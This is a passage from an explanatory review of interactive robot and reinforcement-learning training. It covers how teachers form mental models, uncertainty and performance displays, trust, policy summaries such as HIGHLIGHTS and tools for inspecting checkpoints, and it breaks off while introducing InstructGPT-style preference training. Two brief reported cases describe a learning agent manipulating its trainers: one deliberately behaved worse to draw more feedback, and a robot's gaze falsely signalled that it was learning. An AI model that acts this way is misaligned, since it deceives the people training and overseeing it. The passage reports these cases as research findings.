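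Suppose an object can pass an obstacle on either side, on paths 4 cm apart, and the person pushes it along the left one. If five predictions go left and five go right, their average distance from the person's position is 2 cm and the score is about 0.9. If all ten predictions miss the person's position by 2 cm in the same direction, the average distance is also 2 cm, but the score is 2. A high score therefore suggests that the policy is wrong, whereas a harmless choice between two pushes could trigger the uncertainty test in Fleet-DAgger.

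When the score crosses a threshold, the system marks the moment and trains only on the part of the recording from there to the end. The headset also shows the policy's predicted paths and where the policy went wrong before, so that the operator can record more examples nearby. For shirt folding, Xu and colleagues started from a policy with an 80% success rate. Another round of corrections raised it to 90% with this guidance and lowered it to 40% without it. For cube stacking, the rate rose from 40% to 55% with guidance and fell to 15% without it. Xu and colleagues attribute the drops to operators who corrected the policy in their own way, with movements too different from those it had already learned.

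Xu and colleagues also compared SteerUMI with HG-DAgger on a real robot. They scored cube stacking by how many stages the robot completed, with 1 as a perfect score. After one round of 100 corrections, HG-DAgger scored 0.84 and SteerUMI scored 0.66. After three rounds, the scores were 0.88 and 0.85. The theory of on-policy data would predict that HG-DAgger does better, because its corrections begin in states that the policy itself reached, while SteerUMI can only test the policy in states that a competent person reached.

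But SteerUMI's rounds were shorter. A correction on the robot took 1.5 minutes, including resetting the scene. An attempt with the handheld grippers took 30 seconds, and about half of the attempts revealed a disagreement, so a useful recording took one minute. With a fourth round, SteerUMI reached 0.94 after 410 minutes, compared with HG-DAgger's 0.88 after 460. HG-DAgger didn't get a fourth round, so the comparison shows that SteerUMI saved time, not that it can reach a higher final score.

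The saving in human effort is modest, since an operator still performs the whole task about twice for every correction. The larger saving is in equipment, because each additional operator needs only another set of grippers rather than another robot. Xu and colleagues had more than 50 sets in use.

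## How does a learner show its teacher what it knows and where it is unsure?

When a robot arm requests help inserting a plug, the operator learns that it can't handle this position, but not whether it could manage from two centimetres further left or whether the last correction made any difference. To decide what to teach next, the operator relies on a mental model, their own picture of what the arm has learned and how it will behave. Suppose the arm has inserted the plug five times in a row, always from the left. An operator who concludes that it has learned the task will stop teaching, even though the arm has never tried from the right.

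A teacher who misjudges the learner's ability can give inaccurate feedback even when every move is clearly visible. In a study by MacGlashan and colleagues, people scored a virtual dog relative to its earlier performance, so if they had misjudged that performance, their scores would also have been inaccurate.

Much of what teachers know about a robot's learning comes from watching it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) calls this implicit communication and points out one way it goes wrong. Someone who has just corrected a mistake expects the robot not to repeat it. But when each update is small, as in HIL-SERL, the arm may repeat the mistake several times even though it is learning. If the robot instead updates once after a batch of corrections, its behaviour changes visibly, but the teacher can't tell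 which correction was responsible.

People also adjust their teaching to a learner's faults. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, cite Huang and colleagues' (2024) finding that robots' errors correlated with persistent patterns in how people taught. They interpret this as teachers distorting their own signals to make up for the way the robot learns. One of Knox and Stone's maze trainers may have been doing this when they decided that only the punishment key worked. Hilpert and colleagues also cite Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), who studied how to measure and reduce mismatches between teachers' mental models and robots. These mismatches seem to arise when a teacher's intentions don't fit the robot's learning process.

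### What prompts people to teach

Hilpert and colleagues wanted to know how people would help a robot if they didn't have to compensate for its reactions. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. After each video they asked how the person would help, collecting 204 written answers in all. One robot had to clean up dirt on an 8 × 8 grid without breaking vases. The other, an arm, had to push a box of medicine across a table to a patient.

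The resulting framework, TOSS, sorts the answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is the behaviour that prompts someone to teach, which could be a lasting pattern or a single slip. People responded to progress as well as to mistakes. Some judged the robot against its own earlier attempts ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and others against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"), so an arm that misses the box by less than before could earn praise from one teacher and criticism from another.

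Many participants wanted to change how the robot moved, for example to make it slower or more precise. Others cared about results, such as finishing one part of the task first or sparing the furniture. Others wanted to give the robot knowledge, such as a map of the room or the positions of the vases. The cleaning robot couldn't have used such facts, because it learned only by storing a value for each action in each state and updating those values from rewards. These participants had a mistaken mental model of the robot, which a display of what it senses and stores might have corrected.

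People suggested praise and criticism, specific corrections, demonstrations and information to bring about these changes. Some preferred to redesign the robot by adding a sensor or a better gripper, or to make the task easier by removing vases.

Some teachers chose not to give feedback because they thought the robot had mastered the task or would learn more by exploring alone, or because they had run out of ideas ("I have reached the end of my wisdom"). A learner that receives no feedback can't tell which reason applies. MILE, which learns from when people intervene, treats a stretch without a takeover as a sign that the robot was doing acceptably, which would be wrong if the teacher had given up.

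The study was exploratory, and one researcher did most of the coding, although colleagues reviewed it. Its main limitation is that participants could only watch, so their answers describe what they would like to do. They might soon have changed their minds if a robot had responded to them.

### Signals a robot can give while it learns

A robot can also signal its state deliberately, and gaze is one of the simplest ways to do this. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Thomaz and Breazeal used a simulated robot's gaze to show its uncertainty and possible next actions. People gave less redundant guidance, but the robot didn't learn any better.

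**Pauses and changes of speed** can also express a robot's internal state. Habibian and colleagues mention a robot that varied its speed along a path for this purpose, and another that repeatedly started to lift an object to show that it was too heavy. These signals require no extra equipment, but they are easy to misread, because an arm might also slow down to avoid a collision. They can also be false, as with the robot in Dallas and colleagues' survey whose gaze made it look as if it were learning when it was not.

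A light or a bar can **display confidence** more directly. One group wrapped a robot arm in a skin of LEDs that showed the robot's status and intentions, so that one person could monitor and teach several robots. Such a display is misleading when the underlying confidence estimate is wrong. For example, if all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, the light will show high confidence when the teacher needs a warning.

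A robot can **state its intention** before it acts, which gives the teacher time to object. This could help an operator prevent a jam, but an arm that makes ten decisions a second can announce only larger steps, such as "inserting now". Announcements seem to work better when they are brief. In one experiment that Habibian and colleagues review, people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately from short, focused spoken messages than from longer explanations.

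A learner's **questions** also show what it knows and where it is unsure. Suppose a robot learning to assemble a chair asks its teacher to choose between two movements. If both movements pick up the leg in the same way but carry it to different places, the teacher can infer that the robot has learned the grasp and is unsure about the destination. Habibian and colleagues describe a method for choosing questions that give the teacher this kind of information. Amershi and colleagues report that, in a study by Cakmak and colleagues, robots that asked questions only some of the time learned as fast as one that asked constantly, and people liked it best when they could invite the questions.

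Augmented reality can draw the robot's planned path over the real table, and a projector can do something similar with simple shapes. The advantage of augmented reality over a screen may be mainly comfort. When researchers asked people to pick out faulty simulated movements in augmented reality and on a screen, the error rates were the same, but people found augmented reality more natural.

A learner can use **touch** to signal uncertainty to a teacher who is looking elsewhere. One robot arm had pads around several joints, and each pad inflated when the robot was unsure how to move that joint. People guiding the arm by hand could feel where the problem was. Mullen and colleagues tried a wristband that vibrated when the robot needed help, together with augmented reality that showed what it had learned. Teams performed better with both devices than with either alone. This makes sense because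 the vibration signaled when to step in, and the augmented reality gave the teacher something to respond to.

Habibian and colleagues conclude from studies like these that robots that communicate their learning can improve teaching and tend to increase trust. Much of the evidence comes from post-session questionnaires with statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned". People can agree with that statement and still be wrong. Checking whether the learner performs better, as Li and colleagues did, is more informative.

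### Showing uncertainty or performance

Li and colleagues recruited people online to train a Tetris-playing agent with TAMER, which learns to predict its trainer's approval. Trainers could practise as often as they liked for seven days. The researchers used data from 51 of them. Sixteen saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far, and 19 saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move.

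The uncertainty measure depended on how close the current board was to boards that had already received feedback:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3,$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances to the three nearest such boards, calculated from 46 features such as column heights and holes. Suppose the distances are 100, 150 and 200. The uncertainty is then 55 + 45 + 30 = 130. If the trainer now presses a key, the current board joins the set, the three distances become 0, 100 and 150, and the bar drops to 52.5. It drops by the same amount whether the trainer pressed the right key or the wrong one.

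| | Game only | Uncertainty shown | Performance shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training, relative to game only | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Moves during training, relative to game only | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Amount of feedback, relative to game only | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines cleared per game by the final player | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

Both displays clearly increased the amount of feedback, but their effects on the final score are much less certain. Compared with the first group, the group that saw performance ended with players that cleared 34% more lines, and the group that saw uncertainty ended with players that cleared 30% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Li and colleagues write about the effects more confidently than these results justify. They do show that the three groups stayed in much the same order throughout training, but successive versions of the same players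 are not independent evidence.

The two displays also changed how much feedback people gave and how long they trained. Based on the group averages, trainers who saw uncertainty gave about 44% more feedback per move than those who saw only the game. Trainers who saw performance gave about 70% less per move but continued for far longer. They apparently spent more time watching, perhaps waiting for something worth correcting.

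Li and colleagues suspected that the uncertainty bars had distracted people from the game and led them to give feedback just to bring the bars down. They found that the group that saw the bars commented on a wider range of boards, a difference that appeared after about 300 moves, while the players were still improving. Within this group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better players.

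They then simulated the distraction. They took the records of trainers who saw only the game and added random feedback to some of the moves that had received none. When they did this to 25% of those moves, the resulting players had about the same final score and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. This shows that distraction is a possible explanation, but they chose 25% because it fitted, and 50% fitted the uncertainty better after the first 400 moves.

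The uncertainty bars may have distracted more empathetic people the most. Among people who saw the bars, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse players (correlation −0.73), perhaps because they wanted to relieve the player's apparent confusion. But Li and colleagues tested 24 correlations in a small sample, so this one could be a coincidence.

### Getting people to do more

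A designer who wants only more feedback can get it in several ways. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment by Knox and colleagues in which an agent deliberately behaved worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent performed worse. According to Amershi and colleagues, visitors to the film website MovieLens rated more films when the site showed them how valuable their ratings were to other users. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report that trainers' engagement can change greatly when they see how their agent ranks against other people's.

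Such methods address a real problem, since TAMER trainers typically give a lot of feedback early and very little later. Whether the extra feedback is useful depends on what trainers are trying to achieve. Li and colleagues quote a maxim from management research, "you get what you measure". The goal of Tetris is to clear lines, so trainers who tried to raise the number of cleared lines were working on the right problem. Displaying a robot arm's success rate would probably also direct operators toward the right goal, but displaying its average speed might lead them to encourage hasty movements that damage connectors.

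### Does correcting a learner lower trust in it?

A teacher's confidence in the learner affects when they step in. Someone who trusts a robot arm too little will take over early and deprive it of practice, but with too much trust they may step in too late to stop it from bending a pin. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that correcting a system can itself reduce the user's trust in it.

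In one experiment, 153 people checked 90 images with boxes drawn around faces, supposedly by an AI system. Everyone marked each image as right or wrong. One group also fixed the boxes, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. In fact, the researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance. Over three rounds, the boxes' accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

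People who fixed the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. This held even when the system appeared to improve, although people noticed the improvement. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember mistakes better when they fix them, because fixing a mistake takes longer than noticing it. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's ratings.

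The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system, so Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested these factors separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They compared four groups, totaling 107 people, and kept the accuracy at 80%. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who fixed boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but this time the effect on trust was not significant, although the paper's summary still reports lower trust. The data for two of the four groups came from the first experiment, so this was not an independent replication.

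Two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, used a system that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some participants could change the list, but doing so had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing relevant words feels like shaping the system, whereas fixing a box around a face feels like correcting its mistakes. This is plausible, but the text system also explained its decisions and the image system didn't, so the explanations may account for the difference. Robot teaching includes both kinds of correction. Freeing a jammed plug repairs an obvious failure, while guiding the arm along a different route often reflects a preference.

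It may matter more to a teacher that people who rely on their impressions can evidently see progress or decline that isn't there. People thought accuracy was falling in the 2026 image experiment and rising in both text experiments, but it was constant in all three.

### What to put in front of the teacher

A performance display can correct such impressions if it covers enough attempts. For an arm that succeeds 80% of the time, the success rate measured over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it could easily go from 75% to 90% without any learning. A teacher who took this for progress might stop too soon.

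A teacher can judge from a learner's performance whether to continue, but also needs to know how to answer a particular request. Rosenthal and Dey studied this in 2010 by varying the information people saw when a system requested a label, including context, the system's prediction and its uncertainty. In one study, people labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted. Amershi and colleagues report that labels in both studies were most accurate when people saw enough context and the system's prediction but not its uncertainty.

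For the plug, the context could be the last few seconds of video, and the prediction could be the path the arm would take next. An operator could see that the path leads into the rim of the socket, which a figure of 40% uncertainty wouldn't show. One risk is that a tired operator may approve whatever path appears on the screen. Rosenthal and Dey's tasks also involved single labels, so it is an inference that the same information would help with a sequence of movements.

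These results seem to conflict with the success of Mullen and colleagues' wristband, which vibrated when the robot was uncertain. The wristband probably worked because it prompted people to show the robot what to do, so they still had to think about the task. In Tetris, any key press lowered the uncertainty bars, so people could lower them without teaching anything useful. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to help as a signal to call the teacher, or to point out the joint or position that needs attention, than as a score for people to bring down.

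## How do people inspect a policy that is still being trained?

Policies with the same success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose two versions of the plug-inserting arm each succeed 80% of the time. One fails occasionally, wherever it starts, while the other fails whenever it starts to the right of the socket, which happens in a fifth of attempts. Their learning curves, which plot average performance against training time, would reach the same height, but only the second has a specific weakness that a teacher could correct with a few demonstrations.

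In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. One trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average, and the other trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Telling these rates apart by conventional statistical standards would take more than a million time steps of driving with each policy. But the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled well, and a person who saw clips of those situations could notice this in under a minute.

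### Who needs what information

People want different information at different points in a project. Retzlaff and colleagues set out the needs for each of their four phases:

| Phase | Who looks | What kind of explanation suits them |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Reinforcement learning experts | Quick checks and exhaustive ones, both comparable across versions of the model |
| Learning | Domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | Explanations in the domain expert's own language that fit the flow of teaching |
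| Evaluation | Domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | Summaries of the learned behaviour that still work for large models |
| Deployment | End users | Fast, brief signals that don't distract |

Retzlaff and colleagues recommend policy summaries mainly for evaluation, but in interactive training, evaluation continues throughout the project. After every round, the operator has to decide whether to continue and what to teach next. Lights and vibrations can guide a teacher during an attempt, but to make this decision the operator needs an overview of many attempts.

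### Choosing a few clips to watch

Most of the footage from an hour of a robot arm's practice shows nothing of interest. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select a few short clips automatically. Their measure of a state's importance is the gap between the best and the worst action value there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

If every action leads to much the same result, the gap is close to 0. Suppose the arm can move in four directions and its value network gives these estimates in three states:

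| State | Down | Up | Left | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in free air | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Plug just to the right of a metal clamp | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Plug tilted against the rim of the socket | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If HIGHLIGHTS could show only one clip, it would show the arm passing the clamp. But only one of the four movements is harmful there, and even a weak policy may have learned to avoid it. A clip of the tilted plug would probably be more informative, because only one movement is any good there. Huang and colleagues use the best value minus the average, which would rank the tilted plug first. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the HIGHLIGHTS measure, which subtracts the worst value instead, makes less sense when there are many possible actions, because the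 worst may be one that no agent would consider.

In the experiments, the software ran each policy through 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps. Each clip showed an important state, the steps before it and the ten steps after it. When the software found a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaced that state's clip with a clip of the new one. For a robot arm that makes ten decisions a second, the five clips would last 20 seconds in total.

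All five clips could show the same kind of moment, so Amir and Amir also wrote a version that favours variety. It compares a new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, so ten near misses with the clamp would take up only one place.

They tested both versions on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase her. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they chose the better agent.

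The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were misleading, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game. The advantage over random clips was clear only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but in a second experiment with 48 people it appeared for every pair.

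The more varied summaries helped most with the hardest choice, between the 200-game and 400-game agents. The odds of choosing correctly between these two were about four times as high as with the basic version. People often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

These agents differed in how long they had trained, so the task was much like choosing between two checkpoints, or saved versions, of one policy. But a teacher also has to find out what the chosen policy can't do. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clips with the largest value gaps tend to show an agent's best performance, and it adds other measures to reveal limitations.

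Viewers may not realise what a summary leaves out. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what else the agent does.

### When people trust a policy

Huang and colleagues designed their method for a supervisor who must decide whether to use a policy and when to take over from it. They call a state critical if a random action there would do much worse than the best one. For each driving policy, they recorded 10,000 time steps, took the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten groups of similar states, and showed people the most critical state from each group.

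Critical states can reveal that a policy chooses the wrong action, treats a harmless situation as critical, or fails to treat a dangerous one as critical. To compare people's reactions to these faults, Huang and colleagues made artificial sets of critical states for Pong and showed them to 72 people. Trust fell significantly only when a set contained a wrong action. Leaving out an important situation didn't significantly lower trust, perhaps because it is hard to notice something that isn't on the screen.

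In the main study, 60 people learned about both driving policies. One group saw the ten critical states, another watched a minute of driving, and a third saw random states. All three groups then rated how likely they would be to take control in further traffic situations. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy. Their answers to a question about trust leaned the same way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

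The same people were less inclined than the other two groups to take over from either policy in critical situations. The clips helped them tell the policies apart, but also made them more comfortable with one that failed in simple traffic. They looked at still scenes and said what they would do, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have prevented more crashes.

### Asking when, why and what if

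The software chooses what a summary shows. An operator who already has a suspicion to check can instead use a policy query to ask, for example, when the arm moves up. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes an earlier system by Hayes and Shah that answers such questions in words. That system searches for a logical expression that covers most of the states in which the policy takes the action, then turns it into a sentence. For the plug, the answer might be "when the force is high and the plug is tilted".

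An answer like this covers many states at once, but it can use only terms that a programmer has already defined. If nobody defined "tilted", the system might report a rule about height that happens to match most of the same states. The system also accepts only a fixed form of question. Retzlaff and colleagues add that an answer about one action may give little idea of how the policy behaves overall.

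ASQ-IT lets users search a library of recorded play for video clips of an agent's behavior. Users choose conditions for the start, the end and the whole of a clip from drop-down menus, and the software finds clips that match. The menus in the highway-driving version allow 30,000 different queries. ASQ-IT was also tested on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. A user could ask for clips in which it did this while the road ahead was clear, then change the query to test a possible cause.

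People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. Amitai and colleagues also observed them forming hypotheses about the agent and ruling some out. During training, ASQ-IT's library of recorded clips would need new recordings after each substantial update, because old clips show an earlier policy. People also can't use the library to answer questions about situations that the policy hasn't met.

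Amershi and colleagues describe a text classifier that users could question and correct. When asked why it had chosen one topic over another, it displayed bars showing how strongly it associated each word with each topic, and users could adjust the bars. Most users significantly improved its accuracy, though they struggled to choose among thousands of words and to predict what else a change would affect. Those effects would be even harder to predict in a policy, because changing one decision also changes which states come next.

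A counterfactual explanation shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes COViz, which shows the outcomes of the agent's action and of an alternative it didn't take, side by side. This suits people because they often want to know why the agent did one thing rather than another. But the result depends on which states the designer picks. When the researchers picked states with large gaps between action values, the agents returned to their original path after a single deviation. The clips of the two outcomes were almost identical, so the researchers had to choose states another way.

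Another kind of counterfactual changes the situation instead of the action. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. Altered game images raised the share of non-experts who identified a fault like this from 57% to 90%. That is a large effect, but being unable to see its own ship is a more clear-cut fault in an agent than most that arise in training.

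Saliency maps are heatmaps over the input image that mark the parts that most influenced an action. They are quick to compute, and a map that highlights a shadow instead of the socket could alert an operator to a problem. But each map covers only one state. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher would have to review hundreds of explanations and might still not understand the overall strategy.

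A heatmap also doesn't explain why the policy preferred one action to another. If the rim of the socket lights up while the arm moves down, the policy may be aiming for the rim or trying to avoid it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers' interpretations of such maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed testing the interpretations a map suggests by changing the scene and checking whether the agent reacts as predicted. For the plug, someone could cover the rim with tape of another colour and see whether the arm still moves down.

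### Explaining a half-trained network

All of these tools are less reliable early in training. HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's value estimates, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent's estimates may not identify the states that people consider important. Suppose long rescues by the operator have led the value network to overrate jams, as can happen with HIL-SERL. Pressing down and lifting then have similar estimated values, so the summary leaves out the jams that the operator most needs to see.

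In the Pac-Man study, people rated HIGHLIGHTS summaries as significantly more helpful than the alternatives only for the agent with the most training. Amir and Amir suggest that the other agents' value estimates may have been too inaccurate to identify the important states, though those agents also had fewer skills to display. They propose combining importance estimates from several agents so that a summary doesn't depend on only one.

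An explanation can also be accurate for one version of a policy and wrong for the next. Early in training, a policy might lift a jammed plug 55% of the time and press down 45% of the time, without having settled on either action. A small update could reverse these figures and change the answer to a query about when the arm lifts the plug. An operator could guard against this by running the same query on several successive checkpoints and acting only on answers that persist. A few random clips would also help, since they don't depend on the value network.

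### Best and worst examples, history and undo

The clearest evidence that inspection tools improve a model comes from supervised learning. *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies of CueFlik, a program that reorders web image search results. A user who wants quiet scenery marks some images as matching and others as not matching, and CueFlik learns to rank the rest.

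The first study compared two ways to show what CueFlik had learned. Some people saw all the images in ranked order, and others saw only the best and worst matches. The second group trained significantly better models, with fewer examples and in less time. Amershi and colleagues suggest that the full list drew attention to uncertain images in the middle, so people kept correcting small inconsistencies and may have taught CueFlik irrelevant details.

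In the second study, people trained better models when CueFlik showed varied examples that represented each group of images than when it showed the best and worst matches, although they spent longer on training. With every display, people tended to keep training after their model had peaked, so they ended with a worse one. One participant noticed the decline but had no way to return to an earlier model.

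The third study added an undo feature and a history of earlier models, with a graph of each model's estimated reliability. People who had the history took more actions and spent more time, but their models were no better overall. Some tried to raise the line on the graph instead of looking at the images, much as the Tetris trainers may have tried to lower the uncertainty bars. People used undo or other revisions in 68% of the tasks that offered them, and doing so led to better final models in the same amount of time.

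For sequential tasks, these displays would have to show attempts instead of images. A person can judge a row of photographs at a glance, but watching ten 30-second attempts takes five minutes, so the software would have to show only the most important moments. The best and worst attempts would also need similar starting positions, because otherwise the worst ones might simply have started in harder places.

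The reliability graph would also be slow to produce. CueFlik could recalculate its estimate from the labels it already had, but a policy has to be run to measure how reliable it is. Testing one checkpoint on 20 attempts would take the arm ten minutes, and 20 attempts are too few for a reliable success rate.

Undo is even harder. In CueFlik, removing an example removes its influence as soon as the model retrains, but if an operator withdraws a bad correction after an hour of practice, the later data still come from policies that the correction helped to shape. Restoring an old network isn't enough, because training would continue from a buffer full of newer data. To fully restore an earlier point, the system has to save the policy, value network, optimiser state and buffer contents together. The operator may still want to keep some of the later attempts, since an off-policy algorithm can learn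 from them.

### Comparing checkpoints

Summarizing two checkpoints separately is a poor way to compare them, because the summaries may show different situations. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a method that looks for states in which two agents would act differently and shows the steps around them. An operator could apply it to the policies from before and after a round of corrections to see where the corrections changed the policy's behaviour.

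If actions are continuous, two checkpoints will differ slightly in nearly every state, so software that compares them needs a threshold or a measure of importance. Some large differences will be harmless, such as a new preference for the left-hand route. A clip can show the operator that behaviour has changed, but someone still has to judge whether it has improved.

### Labelling attempts in one place

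Operators need a way to respond to the problems they find. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface for browsing recorded attempts and giving five kinds of feedback. People can rate an attempt with a slider, drag several attempts into order, correct part of one, demonstrate the task, or mark important features. The software converts all of this feedback into a common format for training a reward model.

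Metz and colleagues built the tool to study which kinds of feedback work best, and for whom. They note that feedback quality may vary with the stage of training, so a person who can easily rank two finished policies may be much less reliable at ranking two that still perform poorly.

RLHF-Blender can train an agent while people label its behaviour, but Metz and colleagues prefer attempts recorded beforehand from agents of different skill levels. Live training requires careful synchronisation between the person, the reward model and the agent. Recorded attempts make experiments easier to run and repeat, but they remove the close link between people's feedback and the agent's training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some of their Pong agents played badly.

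### Changing settings during a run

Sometimes the problem is in the training settings rather than the data. A robot arm may stop exploring too early, or its updates may be so large that it forgets what it has learned. *Interactive Training* (2025) provides a dashboard where a person can change the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, without stopping the job. They can also start a new branch from an earlier checkpoint, keeping both histories for comparison.

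*Interactive Training* describes a test with a person, in which an expert adjusted the learning rate while a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. That run had a lower validation loss, meaning fewer prediction errors on held-out text, than a run with a fixed schedule. The comparison involved only one expert and one schedule, so a better schedule might have done as well without anyone watching. The paper also acknowledges that another expert might make different changes and get a different result, so the software logs every change for later replay.

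The first version worked with one training library and a fixed list of commands. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets each training program declare which settings people may change and which actions they may request. Requests from people, scripts and language models join a queue. The program applies each request only at a control point, a moment in the training loop that the developer has marked as safe, and then records whether it succeeded. For a robot arm, a sensible control point would be between attempts, because changing a setting halfway through an insertion would make the result hard to interpret.

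A journal records the requests, their results, the scores and the checkpoints in chronological order. An operator who returns to a run after several hours and finds that performance has dropped could use it to check whether the drop began before or after a change in settings.

One of the five demonstrations used reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 as the controller. The first round ran without the controller and reached 3.2% accuracy on the hardest puzzles. In each of seven later rounds, GPT-5.5 planned the settings for a fresh model, adjusted them during training and wrote down a lesson for the next round. The fifth of these started with the hardest puzzles and stalled at 15.4%. The next two used more early exploration and more medium-difficulty puzzles, and reached 20.8% and 23.2%.

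The improvement is large, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from intervening during training. GPT-5.5 also chose new starting settings for each round, and seven rounds of ordinary trial and error might have found good ones too. Zhang and colleagues say that the scores are not controlled comparisons. Testing the effect of intervening would require a second group of runs with the same starting settings and no changes during training.

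The system also pauses training while it waits for the language model's decision. That is acceptable in a simulation, but it would leave a physical robot's arm idle. If the arm kept moving, the decision could arrive after training had moved on, which the software doesn't yet handle.

### From finding a fault to fixing it

People can prefer an explanation, or even spot faults more accurately with it, without the policy improving. Amir and Amir's participants compared finished agents, and Huang and colleagues' participants said when they would take control. Neither group trained the policies further, so these studies can't show whether better inspection leads to better teaching.

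Rachum and colleagues report that LEGIBLE, a 2025 method, diagnosed faults in trained agents and repaired them without retraining. Its best result was a 273% increase in total reward on one highway-driving task. The study didn't compare LEGIBLE with other explanation methods.

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark for such comparisons. They break an agent, for instance by training it with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so that it chooses small treasures nearby over larger ones further away. In another task, a temperature sensor in a data centre reads 5°C too high. A coding agent then tries to repair the fault using one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. The score is how well the repaired agent performs, so a convincing explanation doesn't raise the score unless it leads to a repair.

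For comparison, another coding agent must make the repair using only the source code, the trained parameters and the environment. This control is important because a capable programmer might find a wrong discount factor in the code without watching the agent. Rachum and colleagues had published the design but no results by August 2026. The benchmark would not show whether an explanation that helps a coding agent would also help an operator, who may know a lot about connectors but nothing about discount factors.

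## How does this work for language models and software agents?

A language model generates text by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for the robot arm, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished response. A 2,000-token solution to a maths problem has a horizon of 2,000, nearly seven times that of an attempt to insert the plug.

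A language model's early choices also shape its later ones. If the model misreads the question in its first line, the rest of the solution follows from the misreading. This is often easy to fix, because the model can write that it was wrong and start again. Software agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files or browse the web, are less able to recover this way. Their state includes whatever the computer sends back, and writing more text can't recall a sent email. Whether a mistake can be undone can therefore change from one step to the next within a single attempt.

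### Preference training

The usual way to train a language model on people's judgement largely ignores the individual decisions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices with the formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for video clips. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts, using scores from the reward model and no new human labels.

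For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the last stage looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

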